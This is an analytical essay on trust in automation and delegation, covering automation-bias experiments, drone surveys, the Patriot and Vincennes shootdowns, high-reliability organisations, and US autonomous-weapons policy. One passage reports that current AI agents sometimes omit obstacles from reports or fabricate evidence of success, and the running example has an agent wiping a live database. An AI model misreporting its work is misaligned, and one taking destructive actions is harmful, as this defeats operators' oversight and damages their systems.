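### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how reliance varies with knowledge of AI. They surveyed about 9,000 adults, split roughly evenly among Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. Patriot missile units got this judgement wrong in 2003 and shot down friendly aircraft, with fatal results.

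Participants did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which part or all of the aircraft's distinguishing features were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most of these ten rounds, they then got advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, and whether to describe the adviser as extensively tested or still in training.

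The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% among people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% among those with a moderate background, and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the low starting point to algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when the evidence favours it. They attribute the peak to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. They think this happens because people who know a little about AI believe they understand it but don't yet know its limits.

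The switching rates don't quite support those labels. If half the advice was right, it contradicted the participant's first answer in about half the rounds. A switching rate of 25% would then mean that people switched in about half of the disagreements, assuming nobody switched when the advice matched their answer. Whether that is too often depends on how good the advice seemed, and participants had little more than a one-line description of the adviser to judge it by. The 16% is less certain than the other figures because few people scored near the top of the background scale.

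Horowitz and Kahn have better evidence that knowledge helps. They looked at people who had done badly in practice and who changed their answers after AI advice. Among those with little background in AI, about half of these changes corrected a mistake, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score. This again fits the rule about trust and self-confidence.

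Participants switched more often when the adviser was described as a tested analyst than as a tested AI. When the adviser was described as still in training, they switched more often for the AI than for the analyst. Many people may assume that even an unfinished machine is better than a novice. An operator who thinks this way could hand work to an agent that nobody has properly tested.

### Do soldiers trust drones?

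What people say about trusting a machine may not reveal what they will do with it, and a dispute over American drones shows how far the two can diverge. In 2014 and early 2015, Macdonald and Schneider asked about 450 soldiers who direct air strikes from the ground, or help to do so, whether they would rather have support from crewed aircraft or drones. *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones* (Askonas and Howard, 2018), a critique of the research, quotes its finding that 63% preferred crewed aircraft when both the aircrew and the troops on the ground faced high risk. The share was almost 90% when the enemy was close and the risk of hitting friendly troops was high. In interviews, controllers said they would prefer one crewed A-10 attack plane to ten remotely piloted aircraft.

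Askonas and Howard, one of whom had directed strikes in Iraq, thought that most of the soldiers simply had little experience with drones. Macdonald and Schneider (2018) replied in *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* that soldiers who had directed armed drones in combat were not significantly more favourable to them than other soldiers. Those with an above-average share of drone missions were slightly more favourable, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. These results don't rule out an effect of experience, because only about 20% of the average respondent's missions had involved drones.

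Macdonald and Schneider distinguish confidence, the belief that a drone can complete a mission, from trust, the willingness to use one. Trust in this sense can be tested against the record of actual strikes. Anderson, Blair and colleagues, several of them drone pilots, argued in *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (2018) that this record contradicted the survey. In the battle for Sirte in Libya, more than 70% of Reaper drone strikes were so close to friendly troops that the ground commander had to accept the risk explicitly, and some landed within 25 metres of the troops. At Manbij in Syria, Predator and Reaper drones fired more than 300 missiles and carried out about 40% of the coalition's strikes. Nearly nine in ten survey respondents had preferred a crewed aircraft in just these circumstances.

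The pilots also criticised the survey's methods. Some respondents were observers with no authority to direct strikes, and the researchers recruited participants by asking earlier ones to suggest others, which tends to produce groups of like-minded acquaintances. The answers predated most of the campaign against Islamic State, in which drone crews gained much of their reputation.

But heavy use doesn't prove that soldiers preferred drones. Anderson and colleagues themselves explain that a drone's small missile can hit one fighter in an alley, where a jet's bomb might kill friendly troops nearby. A controller in that position would choose the missile whatever they thought of remote pilots. The strike record can't separate feelings about remote pilots from what the aircraft could do, as the question about the A-10s was meant to. Across the whole campaign, drones made only 9% of strikes in 2016,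 although they flew a third of the US Air Force's sorties in the region. That figure is also hard to interpret because drones spent much of their time finding targets for other aircraft. The pilots were also defending their own profession.

The preference for crewed aircraft may have been partly sound judgement. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2018) pointed out that drone pilots saw the battlefield through a "soda straw", in sharp detail but without the wider view. Askonas and Howard, however, counted only one documented case of a drone mistakenly killing or injuring American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan, compared with dozens for crewed aircraft. But crewed aircraft flew many more missions, so the counts don't show which was safer.

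To predict delegation, I would put more weight on the strikes than on the survey. Whatever distrust soldiers felt in 2014 did not keep them from using drones at close range once drones were the best tool available. The case is weaker evidence about autonomy, because a person flew each drone.

Surveys about autonomous weapons do find reluctance, though they too measure only what people say. In *Trust but Verify*, published by the Modern War Institute, Paul Lushenko describes surveying nearly 100 senior American officers in late 2023 about hypothetical AI systems. The officers trusted a system more if it was precise, had human supervision and was not used to kill. One officer wanted accuracy above 95% before accepting strikes for which no human could be held accountable. Nearly 500 officer cadets were more trusting, and more willing to accept a system that misidentified targets, particularly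 if it contributed a lot to the mission. So even within one country's forces, the reliability people demand seems to vary with who is asked and what they stand to gain.

### Why review weakens as failures become rare

People who monitor a machine tend to miss a larger share of its failures as it becomes more reliable. Researchers call this complacency, though the behaviour is natural. If the shop's agent fails once in 1,000 repairs and the shop does 1,000 a year, a developer who reads every one will find about one fault a year. Most people would start to skim, especially if they had other work to do.

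It is hard to predict who will miss automation's failures. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which participants monitored automation whose reliability stayed constant. Participants whose questionnaire answers suggested they were prone to complacency caught 53% of its failures, while those who seemed less prone to it caught only 19%. Lee and See suggest that people who trust readily may also be better at adjusting their trust. Choosing reviewers for their suspicion of automation might therefore not produce the most careful monitoring.

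An agent can cause more damage after it improves if its reviewer becomes complacent while the agent still needs review. Suppose the shop's agent fails at 100 repairs in 1,000 and the developer catches 80% of the failures, so 20 reach the live database. A new version fails at 50, but the developer relaxes and catches only 20% of them, so 40 get through. If a later version fails at ten, fewer failures reach the database than at the start, even if the developer catches none.

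If reviewers catch a smaller share of failures as the agent improves, an operator that measured that share a year ago will overestimate how well review protects it. The shop could measure the current share by adding repairs with known faults to the developer's queue and counting how many the developer catches, which would also give the developer something to find. An automatic check such as Claude Code's classifier also makes mistakes, but it doesn't lose concentration after a thousand harmless commands.

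### What misjudging reliability costs

An operator decides whether to delegate based on how reliable it thinks the agent is, and the evidence suggests that this estimate can be too high or too low. The two errors have different costs, so they don't cancel out. Suppose the shop's agent succeeds 99% of the time but the developer believes the figure is 90%. If a failure costs $1,000, the developer keeps paying $50 for reviews that each prevent an average of $8 in losses, which wastes $42,000 over 1,000 repairs. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time and the developer believes the figure is 99%, the shop drops reviews that would each have prevented an average of $80 in losses, and ends up $30,000 worse off over 1,000 repairs.

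With $1 million at stake, needless review still wastes at most $50 per repair. But if the developer thinks the agent fails once in 100,000 repairs and it actually fails once in 1,000, dropping review costs the shop an average of $750 per repair, or $750,000 over the year. An operator in that position should want much stronger evidence to stop reviewing than to resume.

If delegation depends on perceived reliability, it can also lag behind real improvements or outpace them. The longest Claude Code runs may have grown smoothly partly because people revise their beliefs about reliability slowly. For the same reason, people could keep delegating for some time after an update has made an agent worse.

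Developers can more easily correct a misjudgement of an agent's reliability if they keep reviewing its work. A developer who distrusts the agent but still checks its output will eventually notice how few errors there are. One who has stopped using the agent gets no new evidence about it, and may keep distrusting it even after several better versions have come out. One who uses the agent without reviewing its work may learn about a failure only when a customer asks what happened to an order.

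## How do organisations run dangerous automated systems with few accidents?

An organisation can make its people better or worse at judging automation. Before the Iraq war of 2003, the US Army taught the crews of its Patriot missile batteries to trust the system, and Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in the war's first two weeks, killing three airmen. The US Navy teaches its crews to doubt Aegis, a similar system on its warships, yet Aegis has had a much deadlier accident. Researchers have long disagreed about whether good habits can keep such accidents rare, or whether some systems will fail however well people run them.

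### How Patriot came to fire on friendly aircraft

A Patriot battery's computer classifies the objects its radar detects, based partly on how they fly and partly on whether they respond to an electronic signal that checks if they are friendly. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only when a person approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it.

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Patriot operates lower down, among ordinary aircraft, where mistaken identity is much more likely, so when the Army fielded the system in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, Iraqi ballistic missiles came too fast for crews to control every step by hand, so they switched the mode on. The Army was pleased with the results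 and kept relying on it. Hawley, an Army psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, warned of trouble in a 1992 paper, but the Army did not act on it.

The first shootdown happened early on 23 March 2003, local time, as a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes how several safeguards failed together. When the plane began its descent, its flight path matched the computer's description of an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The description was very broad because it covered such missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado should have identified itself with an encrypted reply, but its equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit didn't display. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler,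 unencrypted code, but the battery hadn't loaded the codes needed to check it.

The crew saw a symbol for a missile heading straight for them and had about a minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they lacked a wider picture of the airspace. They queried the aircraft, got no reply and fired, killing both people aboard. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had acted in "perceived self-defense" and followed the rules. Their training had taught them to engage early and trust the system. The British inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its path changed.

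A person approved this shot. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) notes that the battery was in semi-automatic mode. The crew were supposed to review the computer's judgement but had almost no independent information to check it against. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", whatever mode it is in.

Commanders then put their launchers on standby, so that Patriot couldn't fire until someone brought a launcher back to ready. On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the batteries ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired an interceptor, which hit a US Navy F/A-18 and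 killed the pilot. Hawley thinks that the interceptor, which steers itself at the end of its flight, searched for the missile and found the aircraft instead.

Central Command's summary, quoted in a news report in the AI Incident Database, differs in saying that a battery mistook the plane itself for a missile, and that the headquarters coordinating air defence then labelled the plane's path a missile track. In Hawley's account, the new safeguard failed because the officer either didn't know or didn't remember what the order would do. Alexey Grigorev made a similar mistake when he approved deleting a live database without knowing that the list of items to delete had changed.

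### Rare targets and many friendly aircraft

Patriot very rarely shot down friendly aircraft, but they made up a large share of the few targets it engaged. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days of war. Patriot shot down two of them, or roughly one in 20,000. It also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, almost certainly destroyed at least eight, and let none do any damage. The two friendly aircraft were therefore 18% of its eleven targets.

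The two figures are compatible because there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. If the computer had mistaken one friendly flight in 5,000 for a missile, the crews would have seen about eight false missiles along with the nine real ones, so only about half of the alarms would have been correct. In a heavy missile attack with few friendly aircraft, nearly all of the same computer's alarms would have been correct. The Board thought that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited that kind of attack but was a poor match for Iraq.

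The web shop would face the same problem if it let an agent cancel fraudulent orders automatically. If only one order in 1,000 is fraudulent, even an agent that wrongly flags just one honest order in 1,000 will cancel about as many honest orders as fraudulent ones. The shop would have to estimate how often fraud occurs, as well as how often the agent errs, before it stopped reviewing the agent's cancellations.

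### What the Army changed

The Army relied on Patriot's automation even though the system's weaknesses were known before the war. The Defense Science Board said that the friend-or-foe equipment had performed badly in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a fix. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, who said that tests had exposed related communications problems as far back as the early 1990s.

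The deaths did lead to limits. After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in wartime, forbade them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a unit to ask permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, so the order did the coalition no harm. According to Hawley, similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

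The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires the crew to explicitly approve each shot. Hawley describes it in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) as a step back from full automation. Training now includes situations like those of 2003 and teaches crews to question how the computer has classified a target. But the Army has not made training much longer, and it moves soldiers to other jobs before they become expert. When tests of new Patriot software depart from the script, crews still make mistakes like those in Iraq.

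Better training may not be enough. After the war, the general in charge of air defence asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that people can reliably supervise a complex automated system at all, because even those who notice a problem are slow to understand what is happening.

### The Vincennes and the Navy's approach

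On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian speedboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an airliner, Iran Air flight 655, took off and flew towards the ship. The ship's Aegis system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a descending fighter. The ship fired two missiles four minutes after the aircraft first appeared on the radar, killing all 290 people aboard the airliner.

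The crew were under severe stress. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the Stark, the year before, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. The official investigators mainly blamed human error, and suggested that the crew had unconsciously fitted the evidence to the attack they expected. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) puts more weight on the displays. Aegis showed an aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so during a battle sailors had to compare successive readings in their heads or on paper.

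In response, the Navy overhauled how it trained Aegis crews, according to the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich in AIhub's *Robust human organizations* (2019), which draws on a later book by Scharre. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compare the Navy's approach with the Army's:

| | Army: Patriot | Navy: Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic identification | One mode that identifies every track | Separate functions that crews can switch on one by one or together |
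| Firing with approval | The system ranks threats and a person fires | The system flags threats and a person fires |
| Firing without approval | Automatic mode; a person can stop the shot | A special setting for threats that meet set limits; a person can stop the shot |
| Preferred practice | Automatic by default, under 2002 guidance | Human decisions, with several qualified sailors helping to identify each aircraft |
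| Training before 2003 | Set drills and trust in the system | Warnings that the equipment may fail |

Aegis and Patriot have much the same technical abilities, so the main difference is how the Navy and the Army use them. A captain can let Aegis identify aircraft automatically while the crew makes every decision to fire, or allow automatic firing only at threats that meet narrow conditions. Hawley complains that Patriot's automatic mode is mostly all or nothing, with few points at which the crew can influence it. The Navy's arrangement is closer to the mixed permissions that the web shop might give its agent.

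The comparison does not show that the Navy's way is safer. Kahn and colleagues illustrate the Navy's sceptical training with a manual from 1991, three years after the Vincennes disaster, so it can't show how that crew had trained. The manual also requires sailors to assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and it doesn't give the right friend-or-foe reply. A crew following that rule might well have fired on the Tornado too. In December 2024, according to US Central Command, the Navy's Aegis cruiser Gettysburg also mistakenly shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea, though both of the fighter's crew survived.

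The accidents are also too few, and the conditions too different, to rank the two services. But the Vincennes shows that distrust of automation can be as dangerous as trust in it. Its crew overlooked correct data that indicated they should not fire, while the Patriot crew believed a wrong classification. An organisation that only teaches its people to be more sceptical of automation will prevent accidents like the Patriot crew's but risk causing more like that of the Vincennes.

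### High-reliability organisations

In the 1980s and 1990s Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts led a group at Berkeley that studied organisations with very few serious accidents despite their hazardous work. These included aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and nuclear power plants. In 1999, Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld identified five practices that they believed explained the good records of such high-reliability organisations:

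1. **Attention to small failures.** Staff report and study every error and near miss. If there haven't been any lately, they suspect that nobody is looking hard enough.
2. **Reluctance to simplify.** The organisation employs people with varied backgrounds and has them challenge one another, so that an odd event gets more than one explanation.
3. **Sensitivity to operations.** A small group always knows what the whole system is doing, and checks whether anything unexpected might be affecting it.
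4. **Resilience.** Teams practise improvising, because they assume that some failures will be of a kind nobody has seen.
5. **Deference to expertise.** Decisions go to the people who know most about the problem, and anyone can raise an alarm and stop work.

Patriot units in 2003 fell short on most of these. In training, batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft, which should have been treated as near misses. The crew that shot down the Tornado was cut off from information about the wider situation. Drills taught crews to follow procedures rather than deal with surprises, and few crew members stayed in the job long enough to become experts. Hawley says that Patriot units were not high-reliability organisations in 2003 and still were not in 2017.

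However, the theory rests largely on studies of organisations that were already doing well, and studying only those can't show whether organisations with bad records have the same habits. Many also worked under favourable conditions. Ding points out that safety did not have to compete with other goals in much of the military work studied, such as flying outside combat. An air traffic controller who is unsure can keep planes apart until the situation is clearer, whereas a Patriot crew that waits may die if the missile is real.

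High reliability also seems to belong to particular units more than to whole services. The carriers that impressed the Berkeley group were in the same navy as the Vincennes, in the same decade. Hawley adds that several of these organisations had to build separate subcultures, which often put them at odds with their parent organisations. A software company that wanted to run agents this way might have to build such a subculture too, since few companies reward staff for reporting near misses.

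### Will some systems fail anyway?

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought good habits could not prevent every accident. In his theory of normal accidents, the most dangerous systems are both complex, meaning their parts interact in ways nobody foresees, and tightly coupled, meaning one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in.

Perrow's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In Scharre's retelling, a leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left one of their valves closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it. The reactor shut down but stayed hot, and pressure rose. A relief valve opened to let off steam and then stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds, but the staff needed eight minutes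 to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one.

Perrow also thought that such systems need two conflicting kinds of control. Because they are tightly coupled, local improvisation could make things worse before anyone else knew of it, so control should be central. But they are also complex, and only people close to the machine can work out what is wrong, which calls for local control. High-reliability theorists reply that good organisations switch between the two, following orders in routine work and deferring to experts in a crisis. The Patriot crew, however, had only a minute, which is too little time to arrange such a switch.

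Scharre concludes that accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems are inevitable over a long enough period. Anything with a constant chance of failure will eventually fail, so this doesn't tell operators how often to expect accidents. A plant with a one-in-10,000 chance of a serious accident each year has only about a 0.3% chance of one in 30 years, which most operators would accept. Scharre's more worrying point is that no one can calculate the rate in advance when failures come from combinations that nobody has thought of. Littlewood and Strigini found a similar limit on estimating the rate from experience, because a clean record proves little about rare failures.

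Normal accident theory seems to fit the F/A-18 shootdown well, since that accident involved radar interference, an ambiguous order and an interceptor that found the wrong target. It fits the Tornado shootdown less well, because people already knew about the friend-or-foe problem, and testers had seen Patriot misclassify aircraft as anti-radiation missiles. Calling such an accident inevitable excuses the people who could have fixed those problems.

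### Were the accidents designed in?

Ding argues that both theories focus too late in a system's life, on how organisations run it once they have it. By then, engineers and procurement officials have already made most of the decisions that affect safety. One study of military aviation accidents estimated that 70% to 90% of those decisions were made in the concept stage.

The American military has usually developed software through a waterfall process, in which officials fix the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the software, and users first try it near the end. If they find a serious flaw, fixing it may mean redesigning the whole system, so the military tends to field it anyway and tell crews to be careful. Hawley recalls warning that an early Patriot control panel was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army had already paid for the panel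 and gave it to soldiers unchanged.

In 1991, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The longer Patriot's computer ran without a restart, the less accurately it tracked missiles. Specialists knew about this and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they didn't expect anyone to leave the computer on for so long. The crew did nothing that looked careless, so better discipline would not have helped. Someone who had watched soldiers use a Patriot in the field might have foreseen the problem.

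Ding tests the argument on four cases, three of them accidents. In the Vincennes case, he found that Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, had fought in the 1970s for a display showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The Navy commented on the design in a single meeting of a few hours. The Patriot case is similar, in that the contractor left crews to deal with the weaknesses of its identification software.

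In the third accident, in 2017, the destroyer John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore and ten sailors died. The ship had touch-screen steering, and its backup mode let several stations take control, so the crew lost track of who was steering. The Navy had modernised the system without consulting its own specialists in how people use machines. When it surveyed crews afterwards, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

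The fourth case is a success. During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, the US Air Force scheduled flights with software from Kessel Run, an in-house team that develops its programs in short cycles and revises them with users. When the number of flights overloaded the tool, the team and its users fixed it within 12 hours. The airlift flew out more than 120,000 people.

These cases make a good argument that design contributes to accidents that investigators blame on crews. Ding chose accidents that other researchers had already used to illustrate the two older theories, which makes the test harder. But four cases can't show how much a different process would have helped. The waterfall process also produced the Patriots that stopped nearly every missile in 2003, and the successful case was a scheduling tool used on a single mission. The McCain's crew were exhausted and poorly trained on the system,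 so a better screen might not have prevented the accident.

One detail from the Vincennes shows how hard it is to separate the theories. Aegis labels each aircraft with a track number. Kristen Ann Dotterway, a naval officer, found evidence that Aegis had automatically replaced the airliner's number, 4474, with one assigned by another ship, and had then given 4474 to an American plane landing on a distant carrier. If so, sailors who asked about 4474 may have received data on the American plane, which really was descending. Perrow's followers can call this a freak interaction. Ding replies that designers who let a computer reassign numbers should have made it alert the crew.

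Companies that use AI agents depend on other people's design decisions in much the same way. The hosting company Railway, for example, delays deletions by 48 hours, which protects all its customers whether or not their developers are careful. But the frequent revision that Ding favours would leave operators even less time to build a record of clean runs with each version.

### Could AI agents work in a high-reliability organisation?

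Dietterich argues that nobody should use AI where the organisation around it can't achieve high reliability. His example is face recognition. Police in South Wales used it at 15 public events to find 234 people with outstanding warrants, but it raised 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of its alarms were wrong. Officers could still use it safely if they had time to check every alarm, but not if the same software ran in a body camera while they faced someone who might be armed.

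By this standard, an agent need not be very reliable, as long as people can catch its errors in time. But Dietterich also wants AI systems to help keep the organisation safe by watching for anomalies and near misses and halting operations when they find a problem. Current agents are not dependable enough for this, since they sometimes leave obstacles out of their reports or fabricate evidence of success. An agent that doesn't report a missing test probably can't be trusted to report a near miss, such as almost wiping a database table.

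Operators can partly overcome this problem because software can record every command an agent issues. If the web shop's permissions block an attempt to delete a live table, the shop can log the attempt and have the developer study it, even if the agent reports that everything went smoothly. This makes agents' near misses easier to investigate than people's, which often leave no trace unless someone admits to them. But the logs will mostly reveal the kinds of near miss that someone thought to look for, and high-reliability organisations worry most about the other kinds.

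Agents also fit badly with the second practice, reluctance to simplify, because an organisation may run many copies of the same agent. Scharre warns that a flaw in one autonomous weapon is likely to exist in every identical weapon, so they could all fail together. Thousands of soldiers, by contrast, are very unlikely to make the same mistake at once. Some will also notice things a machine can't. In 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported five American nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five, and reported a malfunction. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the warning.

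Suppose that 1,000 shops use the same agent, which has a one-in-1,000 chance of wiping a shop's database on any given day. If the failures are independent, about one shop a day loses its data, and the chance that ten or more do so on the same day is less than one in a million. If all the copies share a flaw that the same event triggers, every shop loses its data at once, about once every 1,000 days. Each shop faces the same risk either way. The second case would be far worse for a hosting company that has to restore the databases, and harder to predict, because the agent would have a perfect record until the day it failed.

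Real agents fall in between, since copies work on different data and may respond differently even to the same request. This gives the erratic agent from the first section another advantage, because its copies are less likely to fail at the same task. Making an agent more consistent makes any unrecognised flaw more likely to affect all its copies at once. Using models from different companies should reduce this risk but may not remove it.

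An operator can also limit how far a shared failure spreads. People approved or triggered both Patriot shootdowns, but they also stopped the system afterwards. Scharre thinks a fully autonomous Patriot could have shot down many more aircraft. Stock exchanges have automated this kind of stop. In May 2010, trading algorithms helped drive the Dow Jones index down by nearly 10% within minutes. American regulators responded with measures that included "circuit breakers", which halt trading when prices fall too fast. These circuit breakers tripped more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015.

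A company running many agents could similarly suspend every copy as soon as a few of them fail in the same way, without waiting to find out why. This works well for failures that are obvious at once, such as a missing database, but every copy may give customers slightly wrong refunds for weeks before anyone notices.

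## Do armed forces wait for reliability before delegating force?

On paper, the American military may not field an autonomous weapon until testers have assessed its reliability and senior officials have approved it. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before full development begins, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before troops receive it. At the second review, the officials verify that testers have assessed the weapon's reliability under realistic conditions, including an enemy's attempts to defeat it, and that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

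The directive sets no minimum success rate, but it requires testing to be consistent with the potential consequences of attacking people or objects that commanders did not intend to hit. This expresses the reliability threshold without a number, since a weapon whose failures do more harm has to be more reliable. The directive also accepts some failures. It aims to reduce the risk to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which by its own definition doesn't mean avoiding all risk by never firing. Allied rules are no more exact. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes a British requirement for "appropriate human oversight" and a NATO one for "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

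The directive also doesn't require a person to approve each shot. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told the news site NOTUS that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop". That is hard to reconcile with the directive itself, which defines autonomous weapons and explains how to get them approved. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the previous version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop. Commanders can exercise their judgment earlier, when they decide where and when to switch a weapon on.

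Many weapons are also exempt from the senior review, although they still need testing. One exemption covers weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks while a person can intervene, which seems to include Patriot and Aegis. Another covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that a person has selected. This category depends on how the military intends to use a weapon, so a drone that could choose its own targets may still count as semi-autonomous if its crew is always meant to choose for it. Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need, and the directive doesn't apply to cyber weapons.

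It is hard to tell whether the senior review has ever held a weapon back. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 report by the Congressional Research Service, which knew of no weapon that had gone through the review. When campaigners asked in 2023 whether any had, an official declined to comment on individual systems. The review may have discouraged developers from proposing autonomous weapons, or developers may have designed weapons to fit the exemptions.

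### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, and told it to review the new version every year. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. But the memorandum requires military AI to be reliable, robust and controllable. It defines reliability as a system's ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions", and gives the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to propose standard testing methods.

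The 90 days ended on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, so outsiders can't tell whether the new version will require more testing or less.

Meanwhile, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued guidance in November meant to reform the lengthy approval process for weapons that shoot down drones, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which it wants to start operating by October 2027. The command's mission includes "winning the cost exchange", according to a memo obtained by Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. This means that American drones should cost less than what the enemy spends or loses because of them.

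### Who decides that a model is reliable enough?

Under NSPM-11, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of these policies is that no company may be able to stop the military from using an AI system that the military depends on. Former officials told Breaking Defense that this was a response to a dispute that had started months earlier (*Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*).

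On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that AI vendors allow the military to put their models to "any lawful use" (Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Anthropic, whose models already ran on the government's classified networks, wanted to keep two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" (Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). He did not object to such weapons in principle and thought they might prove critical to national defence. According to his statement, Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

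Amodei says the Pentagon threatened to drop Anthropic, to label it a "supply chain risk" and to use emergency powers to force it to remove the safeguards. The administration then used the supply-chain label to cancel the company's federal contracts and began moving to other suppliers. Anthropic challenged this in two lawsuits, both still ongoing in June. Breaking Defense reports that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Claude Mythos despite this, and that NSPM-11 allows such exceptions for up to a year.

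The two sides also disagree about how the dispute began. Breaking Defense reports that Anthropic had questioned the use of Claude in planning operations against Venezuela and Iran, but Amodei says the company never objected to particular operations.

The Pentagon's public demand was about who makes the decision and didn't depend on the models being reliable. The Pentagon could insist on a contract that allows any lawful use and still keep a model that fails its tests out of weapons. If officials applied Directive 3000.09 strictly and Amodei was right about the models, Anthropic's exception would have changed nothing in practice, but Anthropic evidently didn't want to rely on that. Its judgement of the models deserves some weight, because a company rarely announces that its product isn't good enough for a large customer. However, the statement gives no failure rates, and Anthropic had other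 reasons to resist, including a belief that these weapons need oversight that doesn't exist yet.

### Will the Pentagon cut testing?

Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth a week after the order. He warned that if an update weakened safeguards or rushed reviews, it could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and he asked what the Pentagon would do about this if it shortened testing. He also raised a risk that ordinary testing can easily miss. An enemy that wants American forces out of an allied country could trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians there, and the ally might then close its bases to American forces.

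Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 update and co-wrote the study of automation bias and aircraft identification, is less worried. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, he trusts the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys. A good argument for this view is that a weapon that fails in combat can get soldiers killed, so commanders have their own reasons to insist on testing. Horowitz also told Breaking Defense that the memorandum contained more continuity than change. Even so, he wants Congress to require by law that people make the decision to use force.

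Jack Shanahan, a retired general who founded the military's Project Maven, thought 90 days was enough for a modest revision but not a sweeping one. He did not see the memorandum as a dramatic break, but he told Breaking Defense that "speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to happen".

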